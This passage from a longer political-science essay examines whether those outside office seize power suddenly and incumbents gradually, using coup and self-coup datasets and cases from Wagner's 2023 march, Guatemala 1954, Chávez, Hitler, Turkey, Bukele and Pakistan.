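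Private actors usually begin with money, staff and political contacts, but they have to hire or persuade people with guns, and each person they approach might inform on them. Filan asked why arms manufacturers, which have plenty of fighter planes, never stage coups. Davidson replied that they need soldiers to use the weapons, that soldiers are strongly committed to the law, and that several competing suppliers would have to collude.

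Davidson could not think offhand of a takeover by mercenaries either. There have been a few, such as in 1978, when the French mercenary Bob Denard overthrew the president of the Comoros, but that was a very small country.

The incumbent can often lawfully take away what officers and private actors have. A president can retire a general, and a ministry can cancel a contract. An outsider who sees this coming may have to act first, even if the plan isn't ready.

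### The Wagner march, June 2023

Wagner was unusual among private companies because it already had soldiers. Prigozhin, a restaurant owner who had catered for the Kremlin, founded it in 2014. The state funded it and let him recruit prisoners. After building up this force for nine years, he used it against Russia's military leadership for about a day.

The government set Yevgeny Prigozhin's deadline. ABC News' *A year ago, Russian mercenary chief Yevgeny Prigozhin challenged the Kremlin* describes the apparent final trigger as a Defence Ministry order for Wagner to sign contracts with the regular military. The order, due to take effect on 1 July, would have taken away much of his independence. He sought an exemption by meeting President Vladimir Putin and campaigning in the media, but failed, according to The Loop's *The downfall of Prigozhin*.

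According to Western officials cited in Picheta's *Wall Street Journal: Wagner boss planned to capture top Russian defense chiefs*, Prigozhin meant to seize Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu and General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, when they visited the border region. Russia's security service learned of the plan two days ahead, so he changed it at the last minute. Two European security sources told CNN that Prigozhin had probably talked of capturing the two men, but that there was no assessment of whether he had a credible plan to do it. US intelligence had also gathered detailed information about the preparations.

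Prigozhin still went ahead after his plan leaked, so a single leak doesn't always stop a plot. The people who hear about it also have to act. One European intelligence official told CNN that senior Russian security officials might have known and kept quiet to see what happened.

On 24 June Wagner's men took the southern military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, but Shoigu and Gerasimov weren't there. A column then drove towards Moscow and shot down several military aircraft on the way. Komin (2023), in *Who Was Prigozhin Counting On to Back His Failed Mutiny?*, writes that most of the armed forces didn't try to stop it. That fits Singh's account of units standing aside. But no army or security unit defected as a whole, and senior officers and regional governors publicly declared their loyalty to Putin, as The Loop notes. Even General Sergei Surovikin, whom Prigozhin had wanted to replace Gerasimov,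 released a video appealing to Prigozhin to stop. Prigozhin called off the march that evening, under a deal brokered by the president of Belarus.

Partlett (2023), in *Why Prigozhin's march on Moscow was not a coup*, sees the march as part of a feud within the Russian elite. Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the defence leadership, not Putin. If so, the march doesn't meet Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, which requires that the target be the chief executive. This makes the march weak evidence about how outsiders seize the top office, but better evidence about whether an outsider can take part of a government by force and leave the rest alone. Prigozhin apparently hoped Putin would side with him, but Putin was still free to refuse, and he called the march treason.

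Under the deal, the authorities dropped the charges, and Wagner's fighters could move to Belarus, retire or sign the contracts that Prigozhin had resisted. Two months after the march, Prigozhin and his top associates died in a plane crash. US intelligence officials preliminarily concluded that someone had deliberately caused an explosion on board, and the Kremlin denied involvement.

### The United Fruit Company and Guatemala, 1954

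Davidson's main example of a company-led coup is the "banana republic", where he says a fruit company arranged a military coup to serve its own interests. He probably means the United Fruit Company, a US firm that owned more than 550,000 acres in Guatemala, according to Christian Ethics Today's *Before Venezuela's Oil, There Were Guatemala's Bananas*. In 1952 President Jacobo Arbenz began a land reform that took some of the company's land.

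The company had no army. A few hundred men under Colonel Carlos Castillo Armas invaded from Honduras on 17 June 1954, with support from the CIA. The invasion went badly at first, but aircraft flew over the capital and radio broadcasts spread rumours that the government was collapsing. On 25 June the Guatemalan army gave up the fight, and its high command demanded that Arbenz step down. He resigned two days later. So even here, officers made the decisive move quickly.

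Historians disagree about how large a part United Fruit played in the overthrow of Arbenz. The journalists Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer called its role decisive in *Bitter Fruit* (1982), citing its publicity campaign against Arbenz and its ties to US officials. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and his brother Allen, who ran the CIA, both owned shares in the company. Later historians who worked from archives and interviews mostly gave more weight to fear of communism. Nicholas Cullather, who wrote the CIA's history of the operation, found that the agency rejected one possible leader for the invasion partly because he was a lawyer for United Fruit, and choosing him would have made the operation look like a favour to the company.

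The Foreign Service Journal (2004) found no proof that the company helped organise or carry out the coup. It quotes José Manuel Fortuny, a former leader of Guatemala's Communist Party, who said the Americans "would have overthrown us even if we had grown no bananas". John Foster Dulles said much the same before the invasion. Neither man was neutral, since Dulles had strong reason to deny acting for a company and Fortuny may have preferred to think his party was the target.

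Recent work has restored some of United Fruit's importance in explanations of the coup. Marshall (2024), in *The United Fruit Lobby*, uses new evidence from the Truman years to argue that the company had significant influence over US decision-makers, though he still regards fear of communist infiltration as the main motive. The historian Aaron Coy Moulton, who wrote the article in Christian Ethics Today, argues that the US government covered up the role of economic considerations. On the present evidence, United Fruit encouraged the overthrow and benefited from it, but the claim that it arranged the coup goes too far.

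Even in the accounts that give the company the largest role, it worked by persuading a foreign government to act. It could do that slowly and mostly lawfully, because lobbying in Washington was legal and Arbenz's police could not reach the lobbyists. The CIA, too, could plan for months outside Guatemala. A powerful foreign backer therefore gives outsiders some of the time they lack at home, though removing Arbenz still took only ten days.

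## What does the historical record show?

Between 1789 and 2008, soldiers ended about twice as many democracies as elected leaders did. Milan Svolik (2014), in *The hunt for stable democracy*, counted 90 breakdowns in that period. Military coups caused 55 of them. Another 27 were what Svolik calls executive takeovers, in which an elected incumbent undermines democracy, usually by abolishing or manipulating elections. Of the remaining eight, six came during civil wars and two during popular uprisings.

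These totals don't test the claim, because they don't show how quickly anyone took power. But Svolik also looked at how old democracies are when each kind of breakdown happens, and the two patterns differ.

### Age protects democracies from coups, but apparently not from their own leaders

Political scientists call a democracy "consolidated" when it is no longer at much risk of collapse. Nobody can observe that directly, since a fragile democracy can survive for years by luck. In the article behind the count, *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), Svolik therefore infers consolidation from patterns of survival. Using a change-point model, Svolik looks for an age at which the yearly risk of breakdown drops sharply and stays low. If the records fit such a drop much better than a steady risk, democracies probably consolidate at about that age. Svolik did this separately for coups and for takeovers.

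The yearly risk of a coup falls from about 1 in 33 to about 1 in 200 after about two decades of democracy. At the higher risk, about 46 percent of new democracies would suffer a coup within 20 years (1 − (32/33)²⁰), compared with about 10 percent at the lower risk. Svolik found no such drop in the risk of takeovers by those in office.

| | Military coup | Executive takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns, 1789–2008 | 55 | 27 |
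| Risk as a democracy ages | Falls to about a sixth after two decades | No lasting fall |
| More likely in | Former military dictatorships, and during the Cold War | New democracies with a presidential constitution or rich natural resources |
| More likely in both cases | Poorer countries with stagnating economies | Poorer countries with stagnating economies |

Some conditions predict both coups and incumbent takeovers, but others don't, which suggests that the two are different processes. The differences fit the idea of legal levers fairly well. A presidential constitution gives one person a fixed term and powers that parliament can't easily take back, and oil revenue lets a government reward its supporters without taxing anyone. Neither is much use to coup plotters until they have taken power.

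The levers may also explain why a democracy's age makes a difference only to coups. After 20 years of democracy, most officers have spent their whole careers under civilian governments and may no longer think of the presidency as something an army can take. But a president's power to appoint judges doesn't change as the democracy ages.

Some of the fall in coup risk could come from sorting, though. Suppose half of all new democracies run a 5 percent risk every year and the other half 0.5 percent. The average starts at 2.75 percent. After 20 years most of the fragile ones have failed, and the average among the survivors is about 1.8 percent, although no country has become safer. Sorting alone could produce a sixfold fall only if countries differed much more than this. Svolik's earlier article, *Authoritarian reversals and democratic consolidation*, deals with the related problem of distinguishing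 consolidated democracies from those that survive thanks to favourable circumstances.

If some countries are permanently more exposed to takeovers, sorting should reduce the risk of takeovers too, so it is a little surprising that Svolik found no fall at all. One possible reason is that a fall of the same size would be harder to detect among 27 takeovers than among 55 coups.

Another possible reason is that coups interrupt some takeovers before they can be recorded. In Egypt, Mohamed Morsi won the presidency in June 2012, and within months he had given himself broad powers by decree and replaced key generals, judges and prosecutors. The army removed him in July 2013. Svolik points out that nobody will ever know whether Morsi would have allowed a competitive election at the end of his term. The records list only a coup, not any takeover it interrupted. Coups are most common in young democracies.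 If officers often step in when an elected leader starts grabbing power, the records will show fewer takeovers in young democracies than there would have been without coups, which could hide a real fall in takeovers as democracies age.

So age may still protect against takeovers, though nobody has shown that it does. The finding about coups is stronger.

Svolik sorts breakdowns by who caused them, so neither finding shows how quickly they happened. His examples of takeovers include Hitler, who needed about a year and a half, and Hugo Chávez, who took more than a decade. The data also stop in 2008, two years before Orbán won his two-thirds majority. *Incumbent takeovers*, an article that presents a newer dataset, reports that scholars have since argued that incumbents are subverting democracies more often.

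### How many coups, and how many takeovers?

Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, or 49.7 percent, succeeded. Africa had 169 of the attempts and the Americas 145, while Europe had only 12. Attempts were most frequent in the mid-1960s and had become much rarer by the 2000s. They succeeded more often from 2003 onwards, when 12 of 18 did.

By July 2026, the number of coup attempts since 1950 had passed 490, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026). That would mean roughly two attempts a year since 2010, compared with seven or eight a year before then. On 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger and said larger revisions would follow.

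Soldiers made at least four serious attempts to seize power between October 2025 and August 2026. In Madagascar, within about three days, an army unit sided with protesters and took control of the capital, parliament impeached the president, and the unit's colonel, Michael Randrianirina, replaced him. In Guinea-Bissau, officers seized power in November 2025, the day before the results of a presidential election were due. Goodluck Jonathan, a former president of Nigeria who was there to observe the election, doubted that it was a genuine coup. Attempts in Benin in December 2025 and Niger in August 2026 failed. Two successes out of four is close to the long-run rate, though four cases are weak evidence.

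The Cline Center has higher totals, with 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts since 1945, and it also lists conspiracies that never reached an attempt. Its success rate, about 54 percent, is similar. But it also counts self-coups, which it calls "auto-coups", and in January 2025 it added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded. The line between incumbents and outsiders isn't always clear. The Cline Center classes the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which involved a sitting president and a crowd of people who held no office, as both an auto-coup and a "dissident coup".

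Gradual takeovers are much harder to count. Svolik's 27 cases all ended a democracy, so they are comparable to successful coups, not to all coup attempts. A fair count of attempts would include President Wade of Senegal, who spent years weakening the checks on him, then lost the 2012 election and left. It would also include Bolsonaro, presumably Orbán, and perhaps leaders whom hardly anyone remembers as a threat to democracy. Such cases are easy to miss because a takeover that stops after two steps may leave only a couple of odd laws as evidence, while a failed coup usually has a clear date and leads to arrests.

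These lists therefore can't show whether the gradual route works better than the sudden one. About half of all coup attempts succeed, but Svolik's figures don't include a success rate for incumbents who try to take power.

### Chávez and Hitler, outside office and in it

Colonels and presidents differ in many ways besides the office they hold. The few people who have tried to take power from both positions offer a better comparison, because their ambition and beliefs stay roughly the same.

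Chávez was a lieutenant colonel when he and other officers tried to overthrow President Carlos Andrés Pérez of Venezuela on 4 February 1992. They took control of several cities but failed to capture Pérez. Chávez surrendered the same morning, went on television to tell the others to stop, and spent two years in prison.

As president of Venezuela from 1999, Hugo Chávez did almost everything by vote or decree. A constituent assembly wrote a new constitution in 1999, and voters approved it that December. In 2004 his majority in the legislature enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32, and his allies filled the new seats. In 2007 he asked voters to abolish the limit on presidential terms, as part of a long list of constitutional changes, and narrowly lost. He accepted the result, tried again in 2009 with a simpler question and won.

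When Chávez's coup attempt failed in 1992, he lost his army career and his freedom. When he lost a referendum on constitutional changes as president in 2007, he gave up almost nothing. He stayed in office, kept control of the court and the legislature, and could wait for a better moment.

Adolf Hitler held no public office in November 1923, when he and his armed followers burst into a Munich beer hall. At gunpoint, they forced the three men who ran Bavaria's government, army and police to promise their support. The three went back on the promise as soon as they were free. The next day police fired on the marching rebels and the coup collapsed. A court convicted Hitler of treason, and he was out of prison by the end of 1924.

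President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. On 28 February, after a fire in the parliament building, Hitler's government obtained an emergency decree that suspended civil liberties. On 23 March parliament passed the Enabling Act, which allowed the cabinet to make laws without parliament. By then police had arrested many Communist deputies, and stormtroopers stood in the chamber during the vote. The act got the two-thirds majority that a constitutional change required. When Hindenburg died in August 1934, Hitler took over the presidency under a law that his cabinet had passed the day before.

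Both men first tried force, in attempts that lasted about a day, and used legal powers once they held office. But Hitler's case supports the claim about lawfulness much better than the claim about slowness. He gained the power to legislate alone within 52 days of taking office. His steps were easy to notice, and they count as an incremental strategy only because they looked lawful enough, and frightened enough people, to avoid decisive resistance.

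Another problem is that both men gave up on sudden force years before they took office, so holding office can't have caused the change. After leaving prison, Hitler rebuilt his party to fight elections, and in 1930 he testified under oath that it would come to power only by legal means. Its share of the vote rose from under 3 percent in 1928 to 37 percent in July 1932. Chávez at first urged his supporters to boycott elections, and decided only in 1997 to run for president. The obvious explanation is that both had learned from failure.

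A defender of the claim could reply that outsiders can lawfully take power only by winning an election. That seems right, but we still can't use these two careers to separate the effect of holding office from the effect of having failed once.

Someone who held office and then lost it would be a better test. François Bozizé, a general in the Central African Republic, seized power in March 2003 while the president was abroad. He won two elections in office, the second of which the opposition called fraudulent. Rebels overthrew him in 2013. He tried to run for president again, but the constitutional court barred him in December 2020. Within weeks he was backing a coalition of armed groups that attacked the capital but failed to take it. Bozizé switched from force to elections and back to force as he gained and lost office, which a lesson learned in 2003 can't easily explain. But he is only one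 person, and he had used force successfully before.

People remember Chávez and Hitler because they failed to take power by coup and then succeeded from office, so they don't represent failed plotters well. Most failed plotters never get a second chance. Two other Latin American officers did, and the presidency gave them legal means of taking more power, but neither entrenched himself. Lucio Gutiérrez helped to overthrow Ecuador's president in January 2000 and won the next presidential election. In December 2004 his allies in congress replaced most of the supreme court, and four months later, amid mass protests, congress removed him. Ollanta Humala led a small army revolt in Peru in 2000, became president in 2011 and left at the end of his term without seriously trying to capture the courts.

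### Turkey and Niger: both strategies at once

In July 2016, incumbents and outsiders in Turkey both pursued power. On 1 July parliament passed a law that ended the terms of most judges on two of the country's highest courts. On the night of 15 July a group of officers closed the Bosphorus bridges, bombed the parliament building and sent soldiers to seize President Erdoğan at a holiday resort, which he had already left. The coup had failed by the next day. The government then declared a state of emergency, which lasted two years, and held its 2017 referendum on the presidential system during it.

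This comparison has an advantage over the one with Chávez because both sides faced the same constitution, economy and political climate. However, the people were different, and the two sides were reacting to each other. Turkey's Supreme Military Council, which decides on promotions and retirements, was due to meet in August, and many observers think the plotters expected it to dismiss them. If so, the officers moved when they did partly because the government was slowly and lawfully removing its opponents. Their failure then gave the government emergency powers that it would otherwise have struggled to justify. Treating the coup and the takeover as two separate cases would therefore count one conflict twice.

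Turkey's government blamed the coup attempt on followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, who denied ordering it. If the government is right, the plotters belonged to a movement that had spent decades placing sympathisers in the army, the police and the courts. In Venezuela, Chávez had founded his secret group of officers in 1982, almost ten years before it acted. In both countries the attempt was over within a day, but outsiders had been working towards some kind of influence for years.

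Niger is a more recent example, where the same man seized power suddenly and has since extended it more slowly. General Abdourahamane Tchiani commanded President Mohamed Bazoum's guard and used it to overthrow Bazoum in July 2023. In 2025 Tchiani became "transitional president", which extended military rule until at least 2030. The regime has also dissolved all political parties, and officers with personal ties to him have moved into sensitive posts. On 29 August 2026 soldiers fought his forces in the capital for several hours and lost.

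The coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou, in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), links the coup attempt to Tchiani's concentration of power. Tchiani did this while the war against jihadist groups went badly, and junior officers and frontline soldiers suffered the consequences with little say in how their commanders fought it. Some had already tried smaller steps. In 2025, soldiers at a garrison in Termit mutinied over shortages and living conditions and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate.

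Tchiani fits the pattern of outsiders who act suddenly and incumbents who act slowly, but legal powers explain less of his behaviour than of Orbán's. His coup overthrew the constitutional order, so his regime gave itself any legal powers he has. Perhaps he goes slowly because he already holds the office and has no deadline. If that is common, holding the office may matter as much as the lawful powers that come with it.

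### The pattern is partly built into the definitions

The main objection to all the counts is that the way cases are selected nearly guarantees the result. Lists of coups leave out slow seizures of power, and lists of executive aggrandizement leave out sudden ones, so comparing them will show outsiders acting fast and incumbents acting slowly even if the real pattern is different.

Suppose, as an invented example, that incumbents and outsiders each make 200 attempts to grab power, 100 sudden and 100 gradual. The coup dataset includes only the 100 sudden attempts by outsiders, and the aggrandizement dataset includes only the 100 gradual attempts by incumbents. The other 200 attempts are in neither. A researcher who merges the two datasets would find a perfect correlation between position and speed, even though the full set of attempts has none.

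Powell and Thyne built their list of coups by starting with every event that 14 earlier sources had called a coup and removing those that didn't fit their definition. They removed 52 seizures of power by sitting leaders, 153 episodes of rebel or insurgent fighting, and 45 attempts to remove a leader by legal means. That left 457 events on the list. The 250 they removed include many of the exceptions that could count against the claim that those in office tend to take power gradually and outsiders suddenly, such as incumbents who moved suddenly, outsiders who fought for years, and outsiders who used the law.

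This was reasonable, because Powell and Thyne wanted a clean list of coups and weren't testing a theory about speed. The 250 events also aren't a proper sample of exceptions, because they include only cases that earlier scholars had mistaken for coups. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, searched for self-coups directly and verified 147 between 1950 and 2022, almost three times as many as Powell and Thyne had come across.

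Svolik finds that the risk of coups falls as a democracy gets older and that takeovers are more likely under presidential constitutions. Neither finding follows from a definition, so the objection doesn't apply to them. They are evidence that the two processes differ, though they don't measure speed. The comparisons of Chávez, Hitler and Bozizé also avoid the objection. Each follows what one person did in different positions, so the definition of a coup didn't determine the result. But there are few such comparisons, and anyone looking for examples will tend to think of those that fit the pattern.

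### What better data would look like

Researchers could avoid the problem by listing every head of government, army chief, opposition leader and rebel commander since 1950 and following each of them over time. They would record any serious attempt to gain control of the executive or remove a check on it, including attempts that failed or were abandoned. They would record position, lawfulness and duration separately, and ideally the person who timed an attempt wouldn't know who had made it.

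The historical record is incomplete. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) records who led each coup between 1950 and 2020. Soldiers led most of them and civilians only a few, and high-ranking officers were the largest group. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation, analyses sudden moves by outsiders (coups) and incumbents (self-coups) in one framework. The biggest gap is slow attempts by people without office. No register of coups would include them, and many probably look like ordinary careers, lobbying or business.

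The answer depends heavily on the missing cases. Under the weak form of the claim, a smaller share of incumbents' attempts than of outsiders' attempts will be sudden. Suppose Goldsmith's 147 self-coups are the sudden attempts by incumbents. If incumbents also made 300 gradual attempts in those years, about a third of their attempts were sudden. If they made only 60, the share is about 71 percent, and the claim is harder to defend. Which figure is closer depends on how many half-finished takeovers researchers count.

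They would also need a rule for when an attempt begins. Chávez's first attempt lasted a morning if counted from the first shot, and almost ten years if counted from the founding of his group. Counting from the first openly irregular act would make nearly every secret plot sudden, while counting from the first preparation would make many coups gradual. Presidents, too, may have been planning before they passed their first suspicious law. It is probably best to report both durations and check whether incumbents and outsiders still differ under each.

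Even perfect records would not settle whether holding office causes people to take power gradually, because those who win elections may already be more patient than those who join conspiracies. Comparing leaders who differ in only one legal power would help, such as those just above and just below Hungary's two-thirds threshold for changing the constitution. If having legal powers makes leaders act gradually, those who narrowly miss such a threshold should turn to sudden or unlawful methods more often than those who narrowly reach it.

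Orbán's party, Fidesz, lost its two-thirds majority in a by-election in February 2015, and in November 2016 a constitutional amendment on the resettlement of migrants failed by two votes. Orbán did nothing drastic in response, as he still had an ordinary majority and most of what he had gained before 2015. He waited until the 2018 election gave him two-thirds again.

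## When does the rule fail?

Many leaders besides Fujimori have seized power suddenly while in office, unlike Orbán in 2015. Some people without office have also gained power over years or even decades.

### How often incumbents strike suddenly

According to an often-repeated count, there were 148 self-coup attempts between 1946 and the start of 2021, 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies. The Washington Post published the count on 5 January 2021, the day before the attack on the US Capitol. It therefore can't come from Goldsmith's dataset, which appeared in 2024 and has 147 events for a slightly different period.

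The near match is less reassuring than it looks, because the number of self-coups depends heavily on the definition. Goldsmith combined eight earlier datasets with new searches, and reports that scholars disagree even about where and when self-coups have happened. Another 90 incidents didn't fully meet the criteria, so a looser definition could raise the total to as high as 237. A stricter definition gives a much smaller total. In *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022) started from the Cline Center's list of 943 coups and self-coups, removed cases that looked more like ordinary coups, and kept 31.

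Of the 30 attempts on their list, 22 succeeded, or 73 percent, compared with about half of ordinary coups. The successes included 18 of 21 attempts in dictatorships, 2 of 7 in presidential democracies, and both attempts under parliamentary government. Elected presidents therefore seem to do worse when they try to seize power suddenly than ordinary coup plotters do. If that is right, it would help explain why elected presidents usually avoid trying. But with only seven cases, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 4 to 71 percent.

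*Coups and Autocoups*, Zhu Qi's thesis on irregular transfers of power, counts 83 attempts by leaders to stay past the end of their term between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 (77 percent) succeeded. This rate is easy to misuse as evidence about sudden seizures of power, because most of these leaders changed the rules. In 37 cases they tried to legalize re-election, and 26 of those attempts worked. Only three leaders refused to accept an election defeat, the method most like a sudden seizure, and all three failed.

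The 77 percent is therefore mostly a success rate for the slow, lawful-looking route. The dataset doesn't count Fujimori's 1992 closure of congress until 1993, when a new constitution allowed him to run again.

Bermeo wrote in 2016 that one exception, sudden power grabs by elected leaders, had become rarer since the Cold War. Since 2016, presidents have tried them in Tunisia, Peru and South Korea, among other places, so it isn't clear that the decline has continued.

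### Soldiers make a self-coup possible

A president who wants to close parliament by force needs armed people to keep its members out. Pion-Berlin and colleagues compared such attempts in countries that were at least minimally democratic and concluded that the army's attitude decided whether they succeeded. In Peru, soldiers surrounded the congress building with tanks. The armed forces also backed the presidents who closed the legislatures of Uruguay and Pakistan. In Indonesia in 2001, President Abdurrahman Wahid declared a state of emergency, but the army refused to support him, and he lost office.

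The causation may be reversed in some of these cases, because officers watch which side is winning and may desert a leader who is already losing. In Ecuador in 2005, the army withdrew its support from President Gutiérrez only after congress had voted to depose him and he had refused to leave. In Gambia, neighbouring states also sent troops to force out Yahya Jammeh, who had lost an election in December 2016 and tried to stay.

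*Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* (Grewal 2024) argues that powerful, politicised armies are more likely to stage their own coups, while weaker, apolitical ones are more likely to assist a president's self-coup. A neglected army has more to gain from a president's favour. It may also be so used to obeying civilians that refusing an order feels like meddling in politics.

Before Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, froze parliament in July 2021, he made a military doctor health minister, put the army in charge of the pandemic response and promoted senior officers to ranks that Tunisian officers had rarely held. The army obeyed his order to shut parliament. One general later wondered aloud to Grewal whether refusing would itself have been an intervention in politics.

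The powers of office can help a leader move suddenly as well as gradually. Saied's appointments were lawful, and soldiers obeyed him partly because he was commander-in-chief, an authority no colonel has.

A leader needs the cooperation of soldiers and also of senior officials, such as judges, police chiefs and heads of agencies. *A theory of autocratic transition by government leaders* (Apolte, 2022) models a leader and *N* of these officials. The leader moves first and either respects the constitution or breaks it. Each official sees the leader's choice, then decides whether to follow without seeing what the others choose. A takeover can succeed only if a large enough share of the officials follow.

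In a democracy, everyone in the model receives a payoff of 1. Autocracy adds a prize, *R*, and if the leader shares it equally with the *N* officials, each person receives 1 + *R*/(*N* + 1). With 99 officials and a prize of 50, each person's payoff rises to 1.5. But an official who follows the leader when too few others do may lose their job or face a court. The public can also stop the takeover while it is under way, by voting or protesting.

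Suppose the takeover needs 60 percent of the officials. An official who expects 70 percent to follow has good reason to join, and one who expects 40 percent has good reason to refuse, even if they have the same morals and salary. This is close to Singh's account of how soldiers behave during a coup. The officials also have to believe that the leader will share the prize, since otherwise their payoff is still 1.

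Apolte finds that public support for the leader, corruption and a weak separation of powers all make it easier for officials to break the constitution together. Takeovers in the model take time, so these conditions should help gradual takeovers too.

### When a leader who could strike prefers the law

Many leaders with a loyal army never attempt a self-coup. In *Riding the Democracy Train*, Cinar (2021) formally models how an elected incumbent who wants more power decides how far to go, and whether to attack democracy unlawfully or dismantle it by constitutional means. Incumbents who keep the army's support can carry out a self-coup, but those who are also very popular prefer the lawful route because it makes the takeover look legitimate and can leave them with more power than a self-coup would. Presumably a leader who wins a new constitution at the ballot box gets permanent powers, while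 one who relies on the army owes the generals for their support.

Some invented numbers, which aren't Cinar's, illustrate the logic. Suppose the lawful route is worth 10 to the leader if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, since a president can survive a lost referendum. A self-coup is worth 8 if it succeeds and −10 if it fails, since the leader may go to prison. Let *m* be the chance that a self-coup succeeds, which depends on the army, and *p* the chance that the lawful route succeeds, which depends on the voters.

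- Expected value of a self-coup: 8*m* − 10(1 − *m*) = 18*m* − 10
- Expected value of the lawful route: 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1

A self-coup is better than doing nothing only if *m* is above about 56 percent. If the army is very loyal (*m* = 90 percent), a self-coup is worth 6.2, and the lawful route is better only if its chance of success, *p*, is above about 65 percent. If the army is less reliable (*m* = 70 percent), a self-coup is worth 2.6, and the lawful route is better if *p* is above about 33 percent. An unpopular leader with a loyal army is therefore the most likely to attempt a self-coup.

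This treats *m* and *p* as unrelated, but they are probably related. Generals may be more willing to back a president the public likes, and Apolte's officials certainly are.

Cinar applies the model to Erdoğan, who came to power through elections and then took Turkey towards autocracy. The title refers to a remark widely attributed to him in the 1990s, that democracy is like a train you get off when you reach your destination.

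In his first years in office, Erdoğan had the support of voters but not of the generals, who had forced out a government led by his political mentor in 1997. A self-coup would probably have failed, so his restraint doesn't show that he preferred lawful means. The period after the failed coup of 2016 is a better test. By then he had purged the army and his approval was high, so the model predicts that he would take the lawful route, and he did put his presidential system to a referendum.

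*A Long Battle* (Somer 2025) finds that Erdoğan's governments relied mainly on control of parliament, which fits Cinar's reading, but that he also used executive power grabs against strong state institutions, civil society and even his own party. A model in which a leader picks one route only partly describes this case, because a leader can use a friendly parliament against one opponent and a decree against the next.

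Fujimori is harder to fit to the rule. He closed congress unlawfully, even though he had the army's support and polls afterward put his approval at around 80 percent. Perhaps he didn't know beforehand how popular the move would be. He could have asked voters for an assembly to write a new constitution, as Chávez later did, but that would have taken months, with a hostile congress still sitting.

### What pushes an incumbent to strike

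All the attempts that Pion-Berlin and colleagues compared followed trouble with a legislature, an election or a high court. Jorge Serrano of Guatemala feared that a corruption investigation would lead to his impeachment. In Indonesia, Wahid's impeachment was already under way. Fujimori's party had few seats in congress, which resisted decrees that would have given him extraordinary powers to fight terrorism.

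A president whose party has few seats doesn't have to use tanks, since he can bargain with other parties. Pion-Berlin and colleagues think Fujimori could have built a coalition, though with difficulty, but didn't want to. The political scientist Gretchen Helmke, whose work they discuss, argues that self-coups become more likely when the stakes are high and presidents believe, rightly or wrongly, that no deal is possible. She says presidents also weigh the risk that congress or the courts will punish them. Pion-Berlin and colleagues object that she leaves out the army, which can make such punishments meaningless.

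An incumbent threatened with removal has a deadline, much like an officer who expects to be dismissed. On 7 December 2022 Pedro Castillo of Peru announced that he was closing congress, hours before it was due to vote on removing him. The army and police refused to help, and congress removed him the same day.

Term limits probably cause fewer sudden power grabs, because a president knows about them years ahead. Most of the methods in Zhu Qi's dataset are ways of changing such rules, and a leader with a friendly legislature or court has time to use them. Zhu Qi found that 29 of the 30 attempts in democracies were in presidential systems, perhaps partly because prime ministers seldom have a term limit to evade.

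An election defeat leaves a leader much less time. Pion-Berlin and colleagues regard the attack on the US Capitol as a self-coup attempt by President Trump. By their account, he first pressed Justice Department officials to say there had been irregularities, state officials to reopen their counts, and the vice president to set the results aside. The crowd entered the Capitol only after these efforts had failed. This order of events is what one would expect if leaders turn to force when their lawful options run out, whatever the attack is called.

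El Salvador is a better comparison, because the same president tried it both ways within 15 months. In February 2020 Nayib Bukele was very popular and had the army's support, but few seats in parliament. He walked into the chamber with about 50 armed soldiers and police and gave members a week to approve a security loan. He threatened to provoke a popular uprising and dissolve parliament if they refused. The supreme court ruled against him a few days later, and he backed down.

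In February 2021 Bukele's party won 56 of the 84 seats. On 1 May, the new assembly's first day, its members voted to dismiss the attorney general and the judges of the supreme court's constitutional chamber. That September the new judges ruled that he could run for a second consecutive term, and in July 2025 the assembly abolished limits on re-election.

Bukele had soldiers and popularity on both occasions. The main difference the second time was his two-thirds majority, which let him achieve far more than he had with soldiers. This complicates Cinar's account slightly, since Bukele's popularity helped him little until an election turned it into seats. It also suggests that levers do more to make a takeover lawful than to make it slow. He captured the constitutional court in a single day, so quickly that some lists count it as another self-coup.

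### Outsiders who take their time

Rebels are the most obvious outsiders who take power slowly. The Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka until 2009, ran their own police, courts and taxes in parts of the north for well over a decade. In Syria, the armed group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham set up a civilian government in Idlib province in 2017 and ruled most of the province for seven years.

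Hayat Tahrir al-Sham governed Idlib for years, then took Damascus in under two weeks in late 2024. The Taliban had also appointed shadow governors and judges in Afghanistan for years before they took Kabul in August 2021, nine days after capturing their first provincial capital. Both groups gained territory slowly but took the national government quickly, which fits the argument that nobody can take an office in parts.

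Rebels are a problem for the idea that breaking the law forces people to hurry. Everyone knew which rebels governed Idlib, but the Syrian government couldn't arrest them. A plotter in the capital needs secrecy because the police are nearby, while a rebel is protected by a defended front line, which can last much longer.

Armies can gain vetoes without taking office. Pakistan's generals seized power in 1958, 1977 and 1999, but civilians have governed since 2008. In November 2024 parliament lengthened the terms of the military chiefs from three years to five. A year later it amended the constitution to put the army chief, Asim Munir, in overall command of the armed forces and give him lifelong immunity from prosecution. He gained these powers without holding the chief executive office.

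A general who gains power this way is an outsider taking it gradually, but he needs elected politicians to use their powers for him. They may do so because they want his support against their rivals, but they also know that earlier generals overthrew civilian governments after falling out with them. The gradual route may therefore depend partly on the possibility of a coup.

Myanmar is a similar but weaker example. Its 2008 constitution reserves a quarter of the seats in parliament for the army and requires more than three-quarters of the votes for important amendments, so the army can block them alone. The generals wrote those rules while they ruled the country, so they got their veto as incumbents. Even with the veto, they still took power suddenly, staging a coup within three months after the main civilian party won a landslide in November 2020.

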